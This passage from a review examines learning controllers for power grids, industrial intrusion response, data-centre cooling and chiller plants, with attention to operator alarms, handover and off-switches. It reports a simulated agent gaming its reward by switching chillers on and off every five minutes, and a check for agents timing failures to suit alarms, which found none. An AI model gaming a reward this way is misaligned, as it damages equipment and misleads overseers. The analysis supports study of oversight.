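This resembles a safety filter but is weaker than the predictive kind, because it picks the best action on the list even if every action leaves a line overloaded, and it often looks only one step ahead. In the competition, the agent checks its actions with the same kind of power-flow calculation that then determines what happens to the grid, so it can be wrong about future demand or the next attack but is rarely wrong about the physics. It would lose this advantage on a real grid, where its calculation of the physics could also be wrong.

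Many agents also return the grid to its original topology once the danger has passed, which makes a handover easier because operators already know that layout. One of the leading agents in late 2020 sometimes made up to 15 reconfigurations in a row, across as many as seven substations, so anyone who interrupted it halfway would have taken over a grid in a layout that nobody had planned.

### Asking a person for help

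The 2021 round tested whether an agent could recognize that it was about to fail. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which agents could send an operator an alarm naming one of three regions as the source of the trouble.

Each agent had an "attention budget" to discourage constant alarms. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget refilled at 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of three. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, and the ideal lead time was 35 minutes. A later alarm would leave an operator no time to study the problem. An agent scored 100 on this part of the test if it avoided a blackout, up to 100 if it failed after a valid alarm, and −200 if it failed without one. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

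The winning agent survived 16 of the 24 weeks and gave a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts. In the other three, its last alarm came ten minutes before the collapse, too late to count. The grid therefore blacked out without a usable warning in one week out of eight, though under a much harsher schedule of failures than a real grid would face. The runner-up also survived 16 weeks and gave valid alarms before four of its eight blackouts.

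Some of the good timing was luck. In two scenarios, both agents sent their last alarm at about the right moment, but they had run out of budget and would probably have sent a later one if they could. Marot and colleagues also looked for signs that an agent had deliberately let the grid fail at a time that suited an earlier alarm, and found none.

They then gave two other agents a simple rule for warning the operator when one line was out and another was overloaded. With an agent that did nothing else, the rule produced a valid alarm in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios. With an expert agent that took corrective action, it did so in only 10. Simulating the loss of further lines in advance raised the numbers to 21 and 13. The expert agent solved many of the problems that set off the rule, so the alarms were often unnecessary and used up the budget. The remaining failures were harder to predict.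 A warning system tuned on a weak controller may therefore work worse with a better one.

No real operator received these alarms, and sending one did not help the simulated grid. The alarm budget refilled at the same rate whether or not the previous alarm had been useful, whereas a real operator would lose patience with useless alarms. The round therefore tested whether agents could predict their own failures, but not whether a person could have prevented the blackout. Marot and colleagues concluded that the agents were not yet trustworthy enough.

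### Better scores and the control room

By 2026, Zetto and colleagues' best agent, which uses an AlphaZero-style tree search, kept the smallest grid running for an average of 98.43% of a 28-day period, compared with 10.5% for doing nothing. It did best with the simplest reward, which depended only on whether the grid kept running. In a separate comparison, agents given only the line loads learned faster and more consistently than agents given all the available data.

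The 98.43% is an average survival time, and the share of months without a blackout could be lower. If the failed months ended halfway through on average, about three in 100 months would have ended in a blackout. At that rate, a real grid would collapse once every two or three years. The figure also averages the best performance reached in each of four training runs, which slightly overstates how well the method performs.

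Training took about 40 million steps. If each step stood for five minutes of operation, that would be 380 years, so nobody could repeat the training on a physical grid. Zetto and colleagues chose the 14-substation grid because it was small enough for many comparisons, and they note that real transmission networks have thousands of nodes. A high score on this grid does not show that the same search would be fast enough on a real network.

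Published plans for topology control in control rooms use AI as an adviser. Marot and colleagues expected operators to remain in charge for the foreseeable future, with AI assistants monitoring the grid and proposing actions. The team behind the 2022 winner also published a paper on fitting such an agent into existing grid operations. In July 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reported that the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission was funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. The funding does not show that the tools work, and the simulated results do not justify letting an agent switch lines without approval. Voltage control has gone further, with a learning system in use on a real grid in China.

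### The Iberian timeline

An advisory system is useful only if someone has time to act on its advice. The Iberian blackout of April 2025 shows how little time there can be. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) includes no AI system in its tree of the blackout's causes.

The Spanish and Portuguese grid failed because its voltage became too high. Alternating-current grids carry reactive power, which delivers no net energy but affects voltage. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) explains that generators and some converters respond automatically, but operators connect lines and reactors manually.

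The times below come from ENTSO-E and from POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarizes the panel's 472-page report.

| Time | Event | Time left before the last link failed |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | First oscillation, in which power and voltage swing back and forth | 30 minutes at its start |
| 12:19–12:22 | Second oscillation; the operators' countermeasures against both work but raise the voltage | 14 minutes at its start |
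| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise quickly | 84 seconds |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off 355 MW of generation | 27 seconds |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW trips near Badajoz | 8 seconds |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW trips in several provinces | 6–7 seconds |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe; automatic disconnection of customers begins | 5 seconds |
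| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are out | 3 seconds |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, stops | 0 |

The cascade was self-reinforcing because each generator that tripped stopped absorbing reactive power. Cutting off customers did not help, because the emergency plans were mainly designed for a shortage of generation. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations lowered the voltage, and could not reconnect them in time.

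If an AI agent had been running this grid, an off-switch would have been of little use after 12:32:57, because the operators would have had 27 seconds to understand the situation, take over and switch reactors by hand, which was already too slow. Under the rules of the 2021 competition, a valid alarm would have had to arrive by 12:23, just after the second oscillation ended and nine minutes before the voltage began its final rise. The panel recommends automatic control of the reactors, which needs a fast, dependable controller but not necessarily one that learns.

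Black-start attempts failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, and engineers had to re-energize those regions from neighbouring areas.

None of the competition agents had trained for a blackout like this one. The final 84 seconds would fit inside a single step of Grid2Op. The competition environment also controls voltage itself, so agents can earn a perfect score without learning to manage it.

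Even a more detailed simulator would have missed some of the causes. The panel found that the overvoltage protection at some generators was set below the required limits, so they disconnected too early. A simulator based on the official rules would have kept them connected. Many small rooftop solar systems, which grid operators could not see or control, also tripped. The panel later used simulations to show that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Simulation was useful for this once investigators knew which faults to include, but that information would not have been available for training an agent before the blackout.

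### Rebooting a process under attack

If an intruder gets into an industrial plant's control network, rebooting a running machine can lock the intruder out, but it can also interrupt the process. Security guidelines leave this decision largely to people. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained an agent to make it.

The test network has three supervisory computers, two programmable logic controllers (small industrial computers that operate machinery) and two water tanks. An attacker scans the supervisory computers, breaks into one, learns how it controls the tanks and then tampers with them. Every 30 seconds, the agent either does nothing or resets one supervisory computer, one tank process or everything. A reset reboots the target and changes its password and network address.

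Le and Stadler trained the agent in a mathematical simulation and tested it in an emulation, where the computers, logic controllers and tanks were all programs in software containers. But the emulation used real industrial communication software and real attack techniques. To make the simulation realistic, they recorded network traffic in the emulation over 40,000 periods, or 14 days.

The agent receives a penalty of 3 for resetting a tank process and 10 for every period in which a tank stays corrupted. If it assigns probability p to a tank being corrupted, waiting one more period adds an expected penalty of 10p, so a reset is worthwhile once p exceeds 30%. If the corruption would otherwise last ten periods, the threshold falls to 3%. The decision therefore depends heavily on the reset penalty, which is constant in the model. In a real plant, the harm from restarting a pump's controller might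 vary from none to dangerous, for example if it happens in the middle of a chemical reaction.

The simulation allowed far more practice than any plant could. Each training run covered five million periods, or almost five years of operation, and training converged in about an hour. The best agent tracked the likely progress of the attack by continually updating 500 guesses. Its costs were close to those of an idealized agent that could see everything the attacker did.

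The agent's costs were higher in the emulation than in the simulation, even though the simulation's traffic data came from the emulation. Le and Stadler expected this, because their mathematical model simplifies the network. The gap would probably be wider in a physical plant. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the agent also has the advantage of updating its guesses with a model of how the attacker behaves. A real intruder might behave differently.

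All damage in the model is also reversible. Resetting a corrupted tank returns it to normal in one step, whereas rebooting a real controller does not recover spilled water. Le and Stadler acknowledge that they have not yet considered operational safety and plan to include safety constraints in a later test on an industrial testbed.

Pogorelec suggests a more modest use of the work, a display that shows operators how likely it is that an attacker has taken over each machine. The operators would then decide whether to reboot. They would also need to check what the process is doing, because the agent's only inputs are six counts of network packets, which don't measure how much water is in the tanks.

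## Live experiments on data-centre server floors

Most learning controllers for data centres have never run real equipment. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) classifies 28 studies of methods for controlling cooling or scheduling computing work. Eighteen tested their method only in simulation, two used a testbed or field trial, and three used a production facility. One person classified the studies from their abstracts, so the exact counts are uncertain.

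Two teams tested learning controllers on working server floors and took opposite approaches to exploration. A team at Google sent random commands to the cooling equipment for three hours, and its controller learned from the results. A team led by researchers at Tsinghua University had its controller learn only from old records, without exploring. Both controllers set fan speeds and valve positions directly, in place of the existing PID loops, so they worked at a lower level than Luo and colleagues' supervisory controller.

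### Random commands within a fixed range

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, by Lazic, Lu and colleagues, describes an experiment on a Google server floor, separate from Google's controller for the whole cooling plant. The floor had dozens of air handling units, each with a fan and a water valve, which cool hot air with chilled water and blow it into the cold aisles. The aim was to keep the temperature in the cold aisles and the pressure difference that pushes cool air through the servers near their targets at low cost. The existing PID loops, one per unit, worked independently, so some units could do little while others ran at full capacity to compensate.

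During exploration, every fan and valve followed a random walk. Every 30 seconds the program computed

new command = old command + random step

with the step drawn evenly from between −Δ and +Δ. If the result fell outside a fixed range, the program moved it back to the edge of the range. Lazic and colleagues took the range from historical data. Where there is no such data, they suggest starting with a narrow range and gradually widening it. They capped the step at Δ because large changes may wear out the hardware.

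Suppose a fan's range is 40–80% and Δ is 3 points. Even if every random step were downwards, the fan would take 14 steps, or seven minutes, to go from the top of its range to the bottom, and a random sequence usually takes much longer. Anyone watching the temperatures therefore has some time to stop the test. If 50 fans vary independently across that range, their average will rarely be more than 5 points from the middle, so the room as a whole gets a fairly steady supply of air. A rack that depends on two or three neighbouring units has less protection, because those units can all be low at the same time.

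The historical range is a limited safeguard because it shows that each fan has run at 40% before, but not that three neighbouring fans have done so at once under a heavy load. Lu and colleagues' method, which expands outwards from a known-safe action, would have checked such combinations against a worst-case model. Lazic and colleagues had no such check, and their exploration rule constrained only actions, not temperatures. In the reviews published by NIPS 2018, which accepted the paper, one reviewer asked whether the team had also monitored temperatures at critical points. The paper plots temperatures and pressures from one exploration run but gives no count of limit violations.

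### From random data to a controller

The team fitted a linear model to the data:

xₜ = Σₖ Aₖ·xₜ₋ₖ + Σₖ Bₖ·uₜ₋ₖ + C·dₜ₋₁

Here x is the list of temperatures and pressures, u is the list of fan and valve commands, and d is the list of conditions that the floor's equipment cannot change, which are the servers' power use and the temperature of the incoming water. The sums run over the last five steps (two and a half minutes) because a single set of readings does not show how the temperatures and pressures are changing.

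With dozens of units and many sensors, such a model could have far too many parameters to estimate from three hours of data. Lazic and colleagues used the floor plan to remove most of them. In their model, the temperature in a cold aisle depends on at most the six closest units, and units in equivalent positions share parameters, so data from one unit also help estimate the parameters for the others.

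To control the floor, the program uses the model to find the sequence of commands with the lowest predicted penalty. The penalty is the sum of squared deviations from the target temperature and pressure, plus squared fan and valve use above the minimum. The program sends only the first command in the sequence, takes new readings 30 seconds later and plans again. This method is called model-predictive control. The repeated planning corrects for errors in the model and changes in the servers' load. The fixed range and the cap on each step still apply.

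Temperature has no hard limit here either. It appears only in the control objective, which penalizes air that is 1°C too cold as much as air that is 1°C too hot. The controller also uses the median of each local group of sensors, so that one broken sensor cannot distort its input. However, the median can hide a real hot spot. For example, if five sensors read 24, 24, 24, 24 and 31°C, the median is 24°C.

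### What three hours of exploration added

Lazic and colleagues trained the same kind of model on three sets of data and let each version run the floor for about a day. The costs below are in the paper's own units, which combine fan power and water use.

| Training data | Average cost when close to both targets | Average cost over all data |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours of random exploration | 110.2 | 115.9 |
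| One week of records from the PID loops | 117.9 | 116.6 |
| Three hours of control without exploration | 140.4 | 139.9 |

The week of records contained 56 times as much data as the three hours of exploration but produced a worse controller. The PID loops had kept the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset above the water temperature, so a model trained on those records can learn the offset without learning what the valve does, much as Luo and colleagues' network learned to ignore commands.

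In the third case, the controller always chose the best commands according to its current model. Early errors in the model can then persist. For example, if the model underestimates a valve's effect, the controller has little reason to move the valve and so collects little data that could correct the estimate.

The advantage over the controller trained on old records is 6.5% when the comparison includes only the moments when temperature and pressure were close to their targets, and 0.6% when it includes all moments. Lazic and colleagues prefer the filtered comparison because a controller can save money by missing its targets, and the one trained on old records missed them most often. That is reasonable, but a 6.5% difference between single days could still be partly due to chance.

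The gap between exploration and non-exploratory control is much larger. The incoming water was warmer during the non-exploratory run, but exploration also did better when the team compared periods with similar water temperatures and server loads. With warmer water and a heavy load, for example, the cost was 144.6 with exploration and 182.1 without it.

The team then compared one day of the new controller with a week of the PID loops, using the same temperature targets. On the cost formula, where lower is better, the new controller averaged 116.7 and the PID loops 142.2. The PID loops scored better when the water was cool and the load light (95.3 against 106.4), but much worse when the water was warm and the load heavy (187.8 against 128.7). Because the formula squares fan and valve use, these scores exaggerate the financial difference. In money, the new controller cost 6% less than the PID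 loops, or about 9% less when it regulated the cold aisles directly.

Lazic and colleagues attribute part of the 9% saving to running at slightly higher temperature and pressure. This reduces the operator's safety margin somewhat, because a warmer room reaches its temperature limit sooner after a failure.

### Learning without experiments

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ruled out exploration because violations are unacceptable in a commercial data centre. They used offline RL, which trains a controller only on recorded operating data. They studied two server rooms that hosted a video-sharing website at a large data centre in China. They had about 20 months of records from Room A and 15 from Room B, at five-minute intervals. Like Google's week of data, these records came from PID loops and included little unusual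 operation.

Ordinary reinforcement learning goes wrong on such records because it overrates unfamiliar actions. Suppose the records show that running a fan at 70% is worth 10 points. Three other speeds, none of them in the records, are really worth 8 points each, but the program estimates them at 6, 8 and 13. If it picks the highest estimate, it will choose the speed overrated at 13. It will also use 13 instead of 10 to calculate the value of earlier actions, so the error spreads to those estimates. An online learner would correct the estimate after trying that speed, but an offline learner can't try it.

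Zhang and colleagues call the resulting gap between true and estimated values extrapolation error. One remedy they describe, MOReL, builds a deliberately pessimistic model of the plant. Whenever the controller takes an action whose outcome the model cannot predict reliably, the simulated run stops with a fixed penalty.

Zhan and colleagues instead train the policy π to maximize

λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² − mismatch

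Q is the estimated long-term value of the policy's command in state s, and λ sets its weight. The second term penalizes distance from a, the command in the records. With commands scaled from 0 to 1, the penalty for choosing a fan speed of 60% where the records show 70% is 0.01, while the penalty for choosing 40% is 0.09. The policy can therefore depart slightly from past practice for a modest predicted gain, but it needs a large one to depart far.

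The mismatch term comes from a physical symmetry. The team trains two models of the room. One predicts how conditions will change over the next five minutes. The other starts from the later conditions and the same command, and works out the change in reverse. Suppose the forward model predicts that cutting a fan will warm an aisle by 0.2°C. The backward model should then give −0.2°C. If it gives −0.05°C, at least one of the models has probably not captured what the command does, and the policy incurs a penalty for choosing it. (The real calculation uses a compressed version of the sensor data.)

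The idea comes from Cheng, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Look Beneath the Surface*, who tested it on simulated benchmarks with as little as 1% of the usual data. Strict time symmetry does not hold for a server room, because heat does not flow from cold air back into hot chips. *An Investigation of Time Reversal Symmetry in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that friction and contact break the symmetry in many robots, and that training on time-reversed data can then worsen performance. Because irreversible actions can also break the symmetry, Cheng and colleagues use a weaker condition. The two models must agree about a change that has already happened, but the room need not be able to run backwards.

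This restraint can fail in situations that the training records do not contain, because both models learn from the same records and can make the same wrong prediction. In six-hour tests by Zhan and colleagues on a small testbed, the symmetry term improved energy efficiency, but the tests did not measure whether it prevents dangerous commands.

### From four cooling units to the whole room

Data-centre operators have become warier of AI. Zhang and colleagues cite an industry survey in which the share of respondents who trusted AI-based decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. The operator in Zhan and colleagues' experiment at first let the controller run only four cooling units in each room, out of 11 in Room A and 10 in Room B, and left the rest to PID loops. After good results, the operator let the controller run six units and then all of them.

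| Units under the learning controller | Period in 2024 | Saving in Room A | Saving in Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 7–9 May, 6.5–7.5 hours a day | 15–18% | 14% |
| Six | 23–29 September | 16% | 16% |
| All | 24 hours in November (A); 55 hours from 30 October (B) | 21% | 20% |

Zhan and colleagues ran the controller for more than 2,000 hours across all their 2024 experiments and observed no violations of the 25°C limit in the cold aisles.

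The controller saved energy mainly by slowing the fans and opening the water valves slightly more. Fan power rises with the cube of speed, so a 7% cut in speed saves about 20% of the power. The reported savings are reductions in the electricity that the cooling units used per unit of server electricity, and they exclude the chillers and pumps that supply the cold water. In Room A this ratio fell from 4.32% to 3.40%, a saving of less than 1% of the servers' own consumption. Opening the valves could have shifted some work to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues checked for this and found that the water temperature and chilled-water pump speed stayed stable after the controller took over, but they did not report the chillers' power use.

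Gradual expansion limits the damage a bad policy can do. With four units under the learning controller, the remaining PID loops can respond if an aisle warms up. That protection disappears once the learning controller runs every unit, so a clean record with four units is weak evidence about how it will perform when it runs the whole room. In the published comparison, the all-unit runs totalled little more than three days across both rooms.

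### A temperature limit that the controller can trade away

Zhan and colleagues put the temperature limit into the reward as a penalty. For cold-aisle temperatures, it is a weight multiplied by

Σ ln(1 + e^(T − 25))

summed over all the sensors. The penalty for one sensor is small below 25°C, reaches 0.69 at the limit and then grows by nearly one for every extra degree.

The penalty is summed across sensors, so cooler air in one place can offset overheating in another. For example, ten sensors at 24°C give a total penalty of 3.13. If nine of them cool to 23.5°C and the tenth warms to 26°C, the total is still 3.13, even though one aisle has exceeded its limit. Savings in fan power can also outweigh a higher penalty. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that penalties may not ensure safety "under certain special conditions", and they propose adding explicit constraints in future work.

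The appendices describe other precautions. The team tested candidate policies on recorded data and inspected their proposed commands before letting any run the equipment. The live system discards faulty sensor data and averages each command with the previous four. But it sends the averaged command directly to the cooling units, and the paper describes no safety filter that checks commands against predicted temperatures.

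Averaging prevents sudden jumps, but it also slows emergency responses. Suppose a neighbouring unit fails and the policy's output for a fan immediately rises from 50% to 100%. After averaging, the fan receives commands of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100%, and reaches full speed 20 minutes after the first command. In the worst cases Lin and colleagues modelled, a hall without cooling would have been far too hot by then.

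The team could take more risks on its testbed, which had 22 servers, one cooling unit and a stricter limit of 22°C. It compared seven controllers at three server loads, running each for six hours at a time. Two rival learning methods, CCA and CQL, cut energy use but broke the temperature limit. CCA normally learns by trial and error in a simulator, but here it had to learn from records, without protection against overestimating the value of actions. CQL has that protection because it lowers its estimates for unfamiliar actions, but such caution is evidently not enough to enforce a temperature limit.

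*LC-Opt*, the simulated benchmark for liquid cooling, shows a similar trade-off. One learning controller that could not move the coolant valves used 8% less cooling-tower power than the standard rules but kept temperatures in the ideal range 65% of the time, compared with 77%.

Zhan and colleagues' own controller never broke the limit on the testbed and had the best energy efficiency at every load. When they made the temperature penalty five and ten times as heavy, energy use rose in some runs and fell in others with no consistent pattern, so a heavier penalty may add little to energy use. The energy results in these runs varied by about 5% for no obvious reason, so smaller differences between the methods probably mean little.

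Lazic and colleagues' linear controller was one of the methods used for comparison. But Zhan and colleagues' description of it includes no exploration phase, so the test does not show whether exploring works better than learning from records.

### How much the trials could reveal

Neither team assigned its controllers to days at random, so the size of the savings is uncertain. The percentages for the six-unit and all-unit runs match a comparison with the PID loops on 6 May, up to six months earlier. Weather, water temperature and the website's traffic could all have changed in between. Other tests by Zhan and colleagues partly address this problem. When the controller took over all the units in each room, energy use per unit of server power fell while the water conditions and server load stayed stable. In Room B, the controller ran four units for two weeks in June and used less energy at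 every level of server load than the PID loops did when they ran the same units for the next two weeks. The controller probably saves energy, but the 21% figure comes from a single day in one room. Alternating the controllers day by day in random order would give a much better estimate.

The commercial interests behind the work also deserve some weight. Global Data Solutions, which employs several of the paper's authors, helped to fund it, and Zhan and colleagues advertise jobs at an industrial AI start-up on the project's web page.

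Judging safety requires a different kind of evidence, because serious failures are rare. If violations occurred independently at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to 13 a year. The hours were also not a random sample, because the operator decided when and how widely to allow the tests.

If a major cooling failure happens once every two years, the chance of at least one is about 11% during 2,000 hours and about one in 5,800 during Google's three hours of exploration. The trials therefore provide a good deal of evidence about how the controllers perform on ordinary days, but almost none about how either would behave after the chillers stopped. Zhan and colleagues observed one unusual event, when the load on one rack fell sharply and then rose again. The learning controller adjusted its unit's fan, while a nearby PID loop left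 its own unchanged. This response is encouraging, but a change in load on one rack is far milder than a loss of cooling.

The training data have the same gap, because neither ordinary records nor a random walk within a familiar range would normally include a loss of chilled water. Lazic and colleagues accept that long-term operation may need further exploration to cover rare conditions and gradual changes. Zhan and colleagues' system can instead retrain on new data every few months, but each retraining creates a new policy, to which the old policy's clean record does not automatically apply.

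Neither paper explains how staff would take back control or what would prompt them to. The PID loops are an obvious fallback in both cases, but neither team reports testing a handover during a fault.

The main risk in Google's approach comes during a few hours that staff can schedule and watch. Offline RL avoids that risk, but the first time its policy departs from past practice on the live floor is also an experiment, so starting with four units was sensible.

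### Savings estimated without taking control

Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, went further in avoiding risk by not controlling any equipment. They studied the liquid cooling of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, using records from 2023 at ten-minute intervals. They trained a model to predict how much power the cooling and other supporting equipment should use under given conditions, and counted any use above the prediction as waste, which came to 85.2 MWh over the year.

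Jadhav and Liu then used the same model to estimate how much energy small changes would have saved. They allowed the coolant to be up to 1.5°C warmer and the flow in each loop to fall by up to 10%, as long as the new settings removed nearly as much heat as before and kept the coolant below a maximum temperature. These changes could have recovered up to 82.1 MWh of the waste. After they removed changes that were too small or too frequent, or that fell outside familiar conditions, 13.4 MWh remained, worth about $810 a year.

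These estimates are much less reliable than savings measured on a live floor. The method counts every interval in which Frontier used more power than predicted as waste and ignores every interval in which it used less. Even a perfectly run plant would appear wasteful, because no model predicts perfectly. The model's average error was 0.0193 MW on the data used to train it and 0.0259 MW on the rest, or about 0.0206 MW overall. If half of the total error lies on the high side, it comes to about 86 MWh over the year, almost exactly the amount Jadhav and Liu identify as waste. The method sets all negative errors to zero, so they cannot offset the positive ones, although Jadhav and Liu argue that random errors largely cancel out over time.

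Some of the 85.2 MWh may still be real waste. To find out, someone would have to change the settings on the machine itself and measure its power use. Frontier's operators would save at most about $4,900 a year, so they have little reason to try.

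## Live experiments in commercial buildings and homes

Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of their two chiller plants and couldn't determine the effects of many commands from old records. Their controller therefore had to experiment while people were using the buildings. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The controller was a modified version of the one that cooled Google's data centres. It had more equipment to manage, and the cooling load changed more often as people came and went.

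### How the controller chose a command

An ensemble of ten neural networks made the predictions. Each network took in 50 sensor readings and a set of twelve commands. It predicted the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes and, for each of the 24 observation constraints, the highest or lowest value the relevant sensor would reach in that time.

The ten networks had the same design but started from different random weights and received the data in different orders. Their predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce, so the standard deviation of the predictions, σ, is a measure of uncertainty. The team retrained the networks every day.

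Every five minutes, the controller worked through these steps:

1. Generate up to 100,000 candidate sets of commands that satisfy all 59 action constraints. Most are close to the current settings, and a few are further away.
2. For each candidate, calculate the networks' average prediction μ and the standard deviation σ, both for energy use and for each restricted reading.
3. For a reading with an upper limit u, keep the candidate only if μ + σ ≤ u.
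4. In 95% of cases, send the remaining candidate with the lowest energy use after adding σ. In the other 5%, explore by drawing a remaining candidate at random, favouring those with the lowest energy use after subtracting σ.

Suppose the chilled water must not exceed 45°F (7.2°C) and the networks predict an average of 44.2°F for a candidate. If σ is 0.5°F, the average plus σ is 44.7°F and the candidate passes. If σ is 1.0°F, the sum is 45.2°F and the controller discards the candidate.

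When the controller compares candidates' predicted energy use, it normally adds the uncertainty to each prediction, but it subtracts it when exploring. Suppose candidate A is predicted to use 400 kW with a σ of 10 kW, and candidate B 410 kW with a σ of 40 kW. Normally the controller compares 410 with 450 and picks A. When exploring, it compares 390 with 370 and favours B, which might use much less energy than predicted. Exploration can therefore waste some energy, but exploratory commands must meet the same limits as any others.

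At 288 decisions a day, a 5% rate means about 14 exploratory commands daily. This is far more restrained than the random walk on Google's server floor, which kept commands within a range but did not predict their effect on temperature. As data accumulate, the networks' predictions differ less and the filter allows commands closer to the limits. The range of allowed commands therefore grows, much like Lu and colleagues' safe region, but without the worst-case check.

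### What the networks' agreement is worth

A margin of one standard deviation is thin. If the errors followed a bell curve and σ captured all the uncertainty, a command that only just passed would break the limit about one time in six. But σ measures only how much the ten networks disagree, so it leaves out random variation in the plant and any error that all ten share.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) warns that networks with highly correlated solutions give a narrow uncertainty estimate even when their common prediction is wrong. An early example appears in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), which describes the method Luo and colleagues used. Networks trained on handwritten digits and then shown letters agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1. In *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), three learned models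 of a simulated environment shared one fixed component for processing inputs. Replacing the history they received raised their disagreement by only about a quarter.

Luo and colleagues' networks all used the same 50 readings, chosen from 176. A fault that affects only the other 126, or that no sensor measures, would not make their outputs diverge.

The size of the search makes these errors more dangerous. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 candidates would break a limit and the filter catches 99.9% of them. Twenty unsafe candidates would still reach the final ranking. Since many of them would save energy by cooling too little, one could easily rank first.

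With help from cooling experts, the team listed a few dozen relationships that any good model should reproduce, such as how energy use changes when a chiller's setpoint moves by half a degree. The average score on these tests became the main factor in deciding whether to use a new model. The team accepted somewhat larger ordinary prediction errors in exchange for a model that responded correctly to commands. The tests can catch an error that all ten networks share, but only in a relationship that the experts thought to list.

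### Three months of alternating days

Each trial lasted three months, in a season between warm and cool weather. The learning controller and Trane's rules ran the plant on alternate days, so each covered every day of the week over a fortnight. Luo and colleagues dropped the first two hours after every handover so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's score. They compared the two controllers over hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

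The learning controller used about 9% less energy than Trane's rule-based controller at one site and 13% less at the other. Part of the saving came from running the cooling towers harder. This supplied colder water to the warm side of the chillers, which reduced their power use by more than the towers' use increased. Trane had tuned its rules before the trials, so the saving might be larger compared with an average plant.

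This design is much stronger than the before-and-after comparisons on the Chinese server floors, but it doesn't show how much the controller would save over a whole year. The controller saved less in hot weather and at high loads, when a plant uses the most energy. Its results also improved during the trial, and Luo and colleagues could not separate the effect of more data from that of software fixes and cooler autumn weather. The figures cover only the chiller plant. If the controller supplied warmer water, fans inside the buildings may have had to move more air, and the figures exclude the electricity those fans used.

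Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers on field tests in buildings and judged that 71% of the tests used methods that might give unreliable results. The rest showed average cost savings of 13% in commercial buildings and 16% in homes, so the savings in the Trane trials are in the normal range.

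A common flaw in these experiments is to control a few rooms and ignore the neighbouring ones. In *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) simulated a building in which an advanced controller let one zone run cooler in winter. That zone's heating cost fell by 18%, or $1.83 over five days. But heat leaked in from the rest of the building, which then cost $1.21 more to heat, so the whole building saved only about 1.5%. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling and measuring the whole chiller plant.

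The safety results are harder to interpret. The team published a chart for one of the sites, where the learning controller met the observation constraints most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. Both sometimes violated the constraints, in some cases because the team had set the limits too tightly. The similar violation rates are reassuring if the violations were also similarly severe, but the rates don't measure severity.

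Luo and colleagues did not test any component separately. Measuring the effect of the uncertainty margin, for instance, would have required running the system with and without it across a range of weather, and the trials were too short for that. Their evidence supports the system as a whole, including the engineers who watched and adjusted it, but cannot show which safeguards an operator could drop.

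### Decisions that outlast the forecast

The number of running chillers was the hardest command to undo quickly, because a chiller could change state only once every two hours. Suppose a plant has two chillers that can each handle 500 tons. At 9 a.m. the load is 450 tons and rising by 50 tons an hour. Stopping one chiller looks good over the whole 15-minute forecast, because it saves energy and every reading stays within its limits. By 10 a.m. the load has reached the remaining chiller's capacity, but the stopped one has to stay off until 11, so the building is short of cooling for an hour.

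Luo and colleagues therefore used fixed rules for this decision, based on past data and on expert knowledge of how many chillers would be safe. The learning controller chose the remaining commands, most of which required planning only 5 to 15 minutes ahead. It also did not control the order in which the chillers took turns. This division probably reduced the savings, but it prevented the learning controller from issuing commands whose consequences it could not predict.

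Members of the team later tried giving control of the chillers back to a learning controller in a simulator (Wong, Dutta and colleagues, 2022, *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*). They rewarded it for saving energy, keeping the temperature in range and sharing the work evenly between two chillers. One standard learning algorithm switched the chillers on and off every five minutes, so after ten minutes each had run for five and the work was perfectly shared. A sensible controller that ran one chiller for four hours earned nothing for balance in that time. The rapid switching earned the higher total reward, even though it would have damaged real chillers.

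Wong and colleagues then split the controller in two. A high-level learner chose which chillers to run and kept that selection for between five minutes and four hours, while a low-level learner adjusted the setpoints. This version ran each chiller for a few hours at a time and used 10% less energy than the single learner and 17% less than a set of simple rules. They had not tested it in a real plant. The design also does not prevent the high-level learner from choosing five minutes every time, so a fixed two-hour limit would still protect the machines better.

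### Who could switch it off

Trane's rules controlled each plant by default. The learning controller could send recommendations, but the plant ignored them until an operator flipped a switch to enable AI control. Control could return to the rules in several ways:

- The learning controller broke a constraint by more than the permitted amount, which triggered an automatic exit.
- It produced no command, because of a software fault or conflicting constraints, which also triggered an exit.
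- Trane or the AI team disabled it because they were uncomfortable with its recommendations.

After a manual shutdown, Trane had to flip the switch again before the learner could resume. This made leaving AI control easier than entering it, which is appropriate when the fallback controller is known to work. A person also had to decide that the cause of the shutdown no longer mattered.

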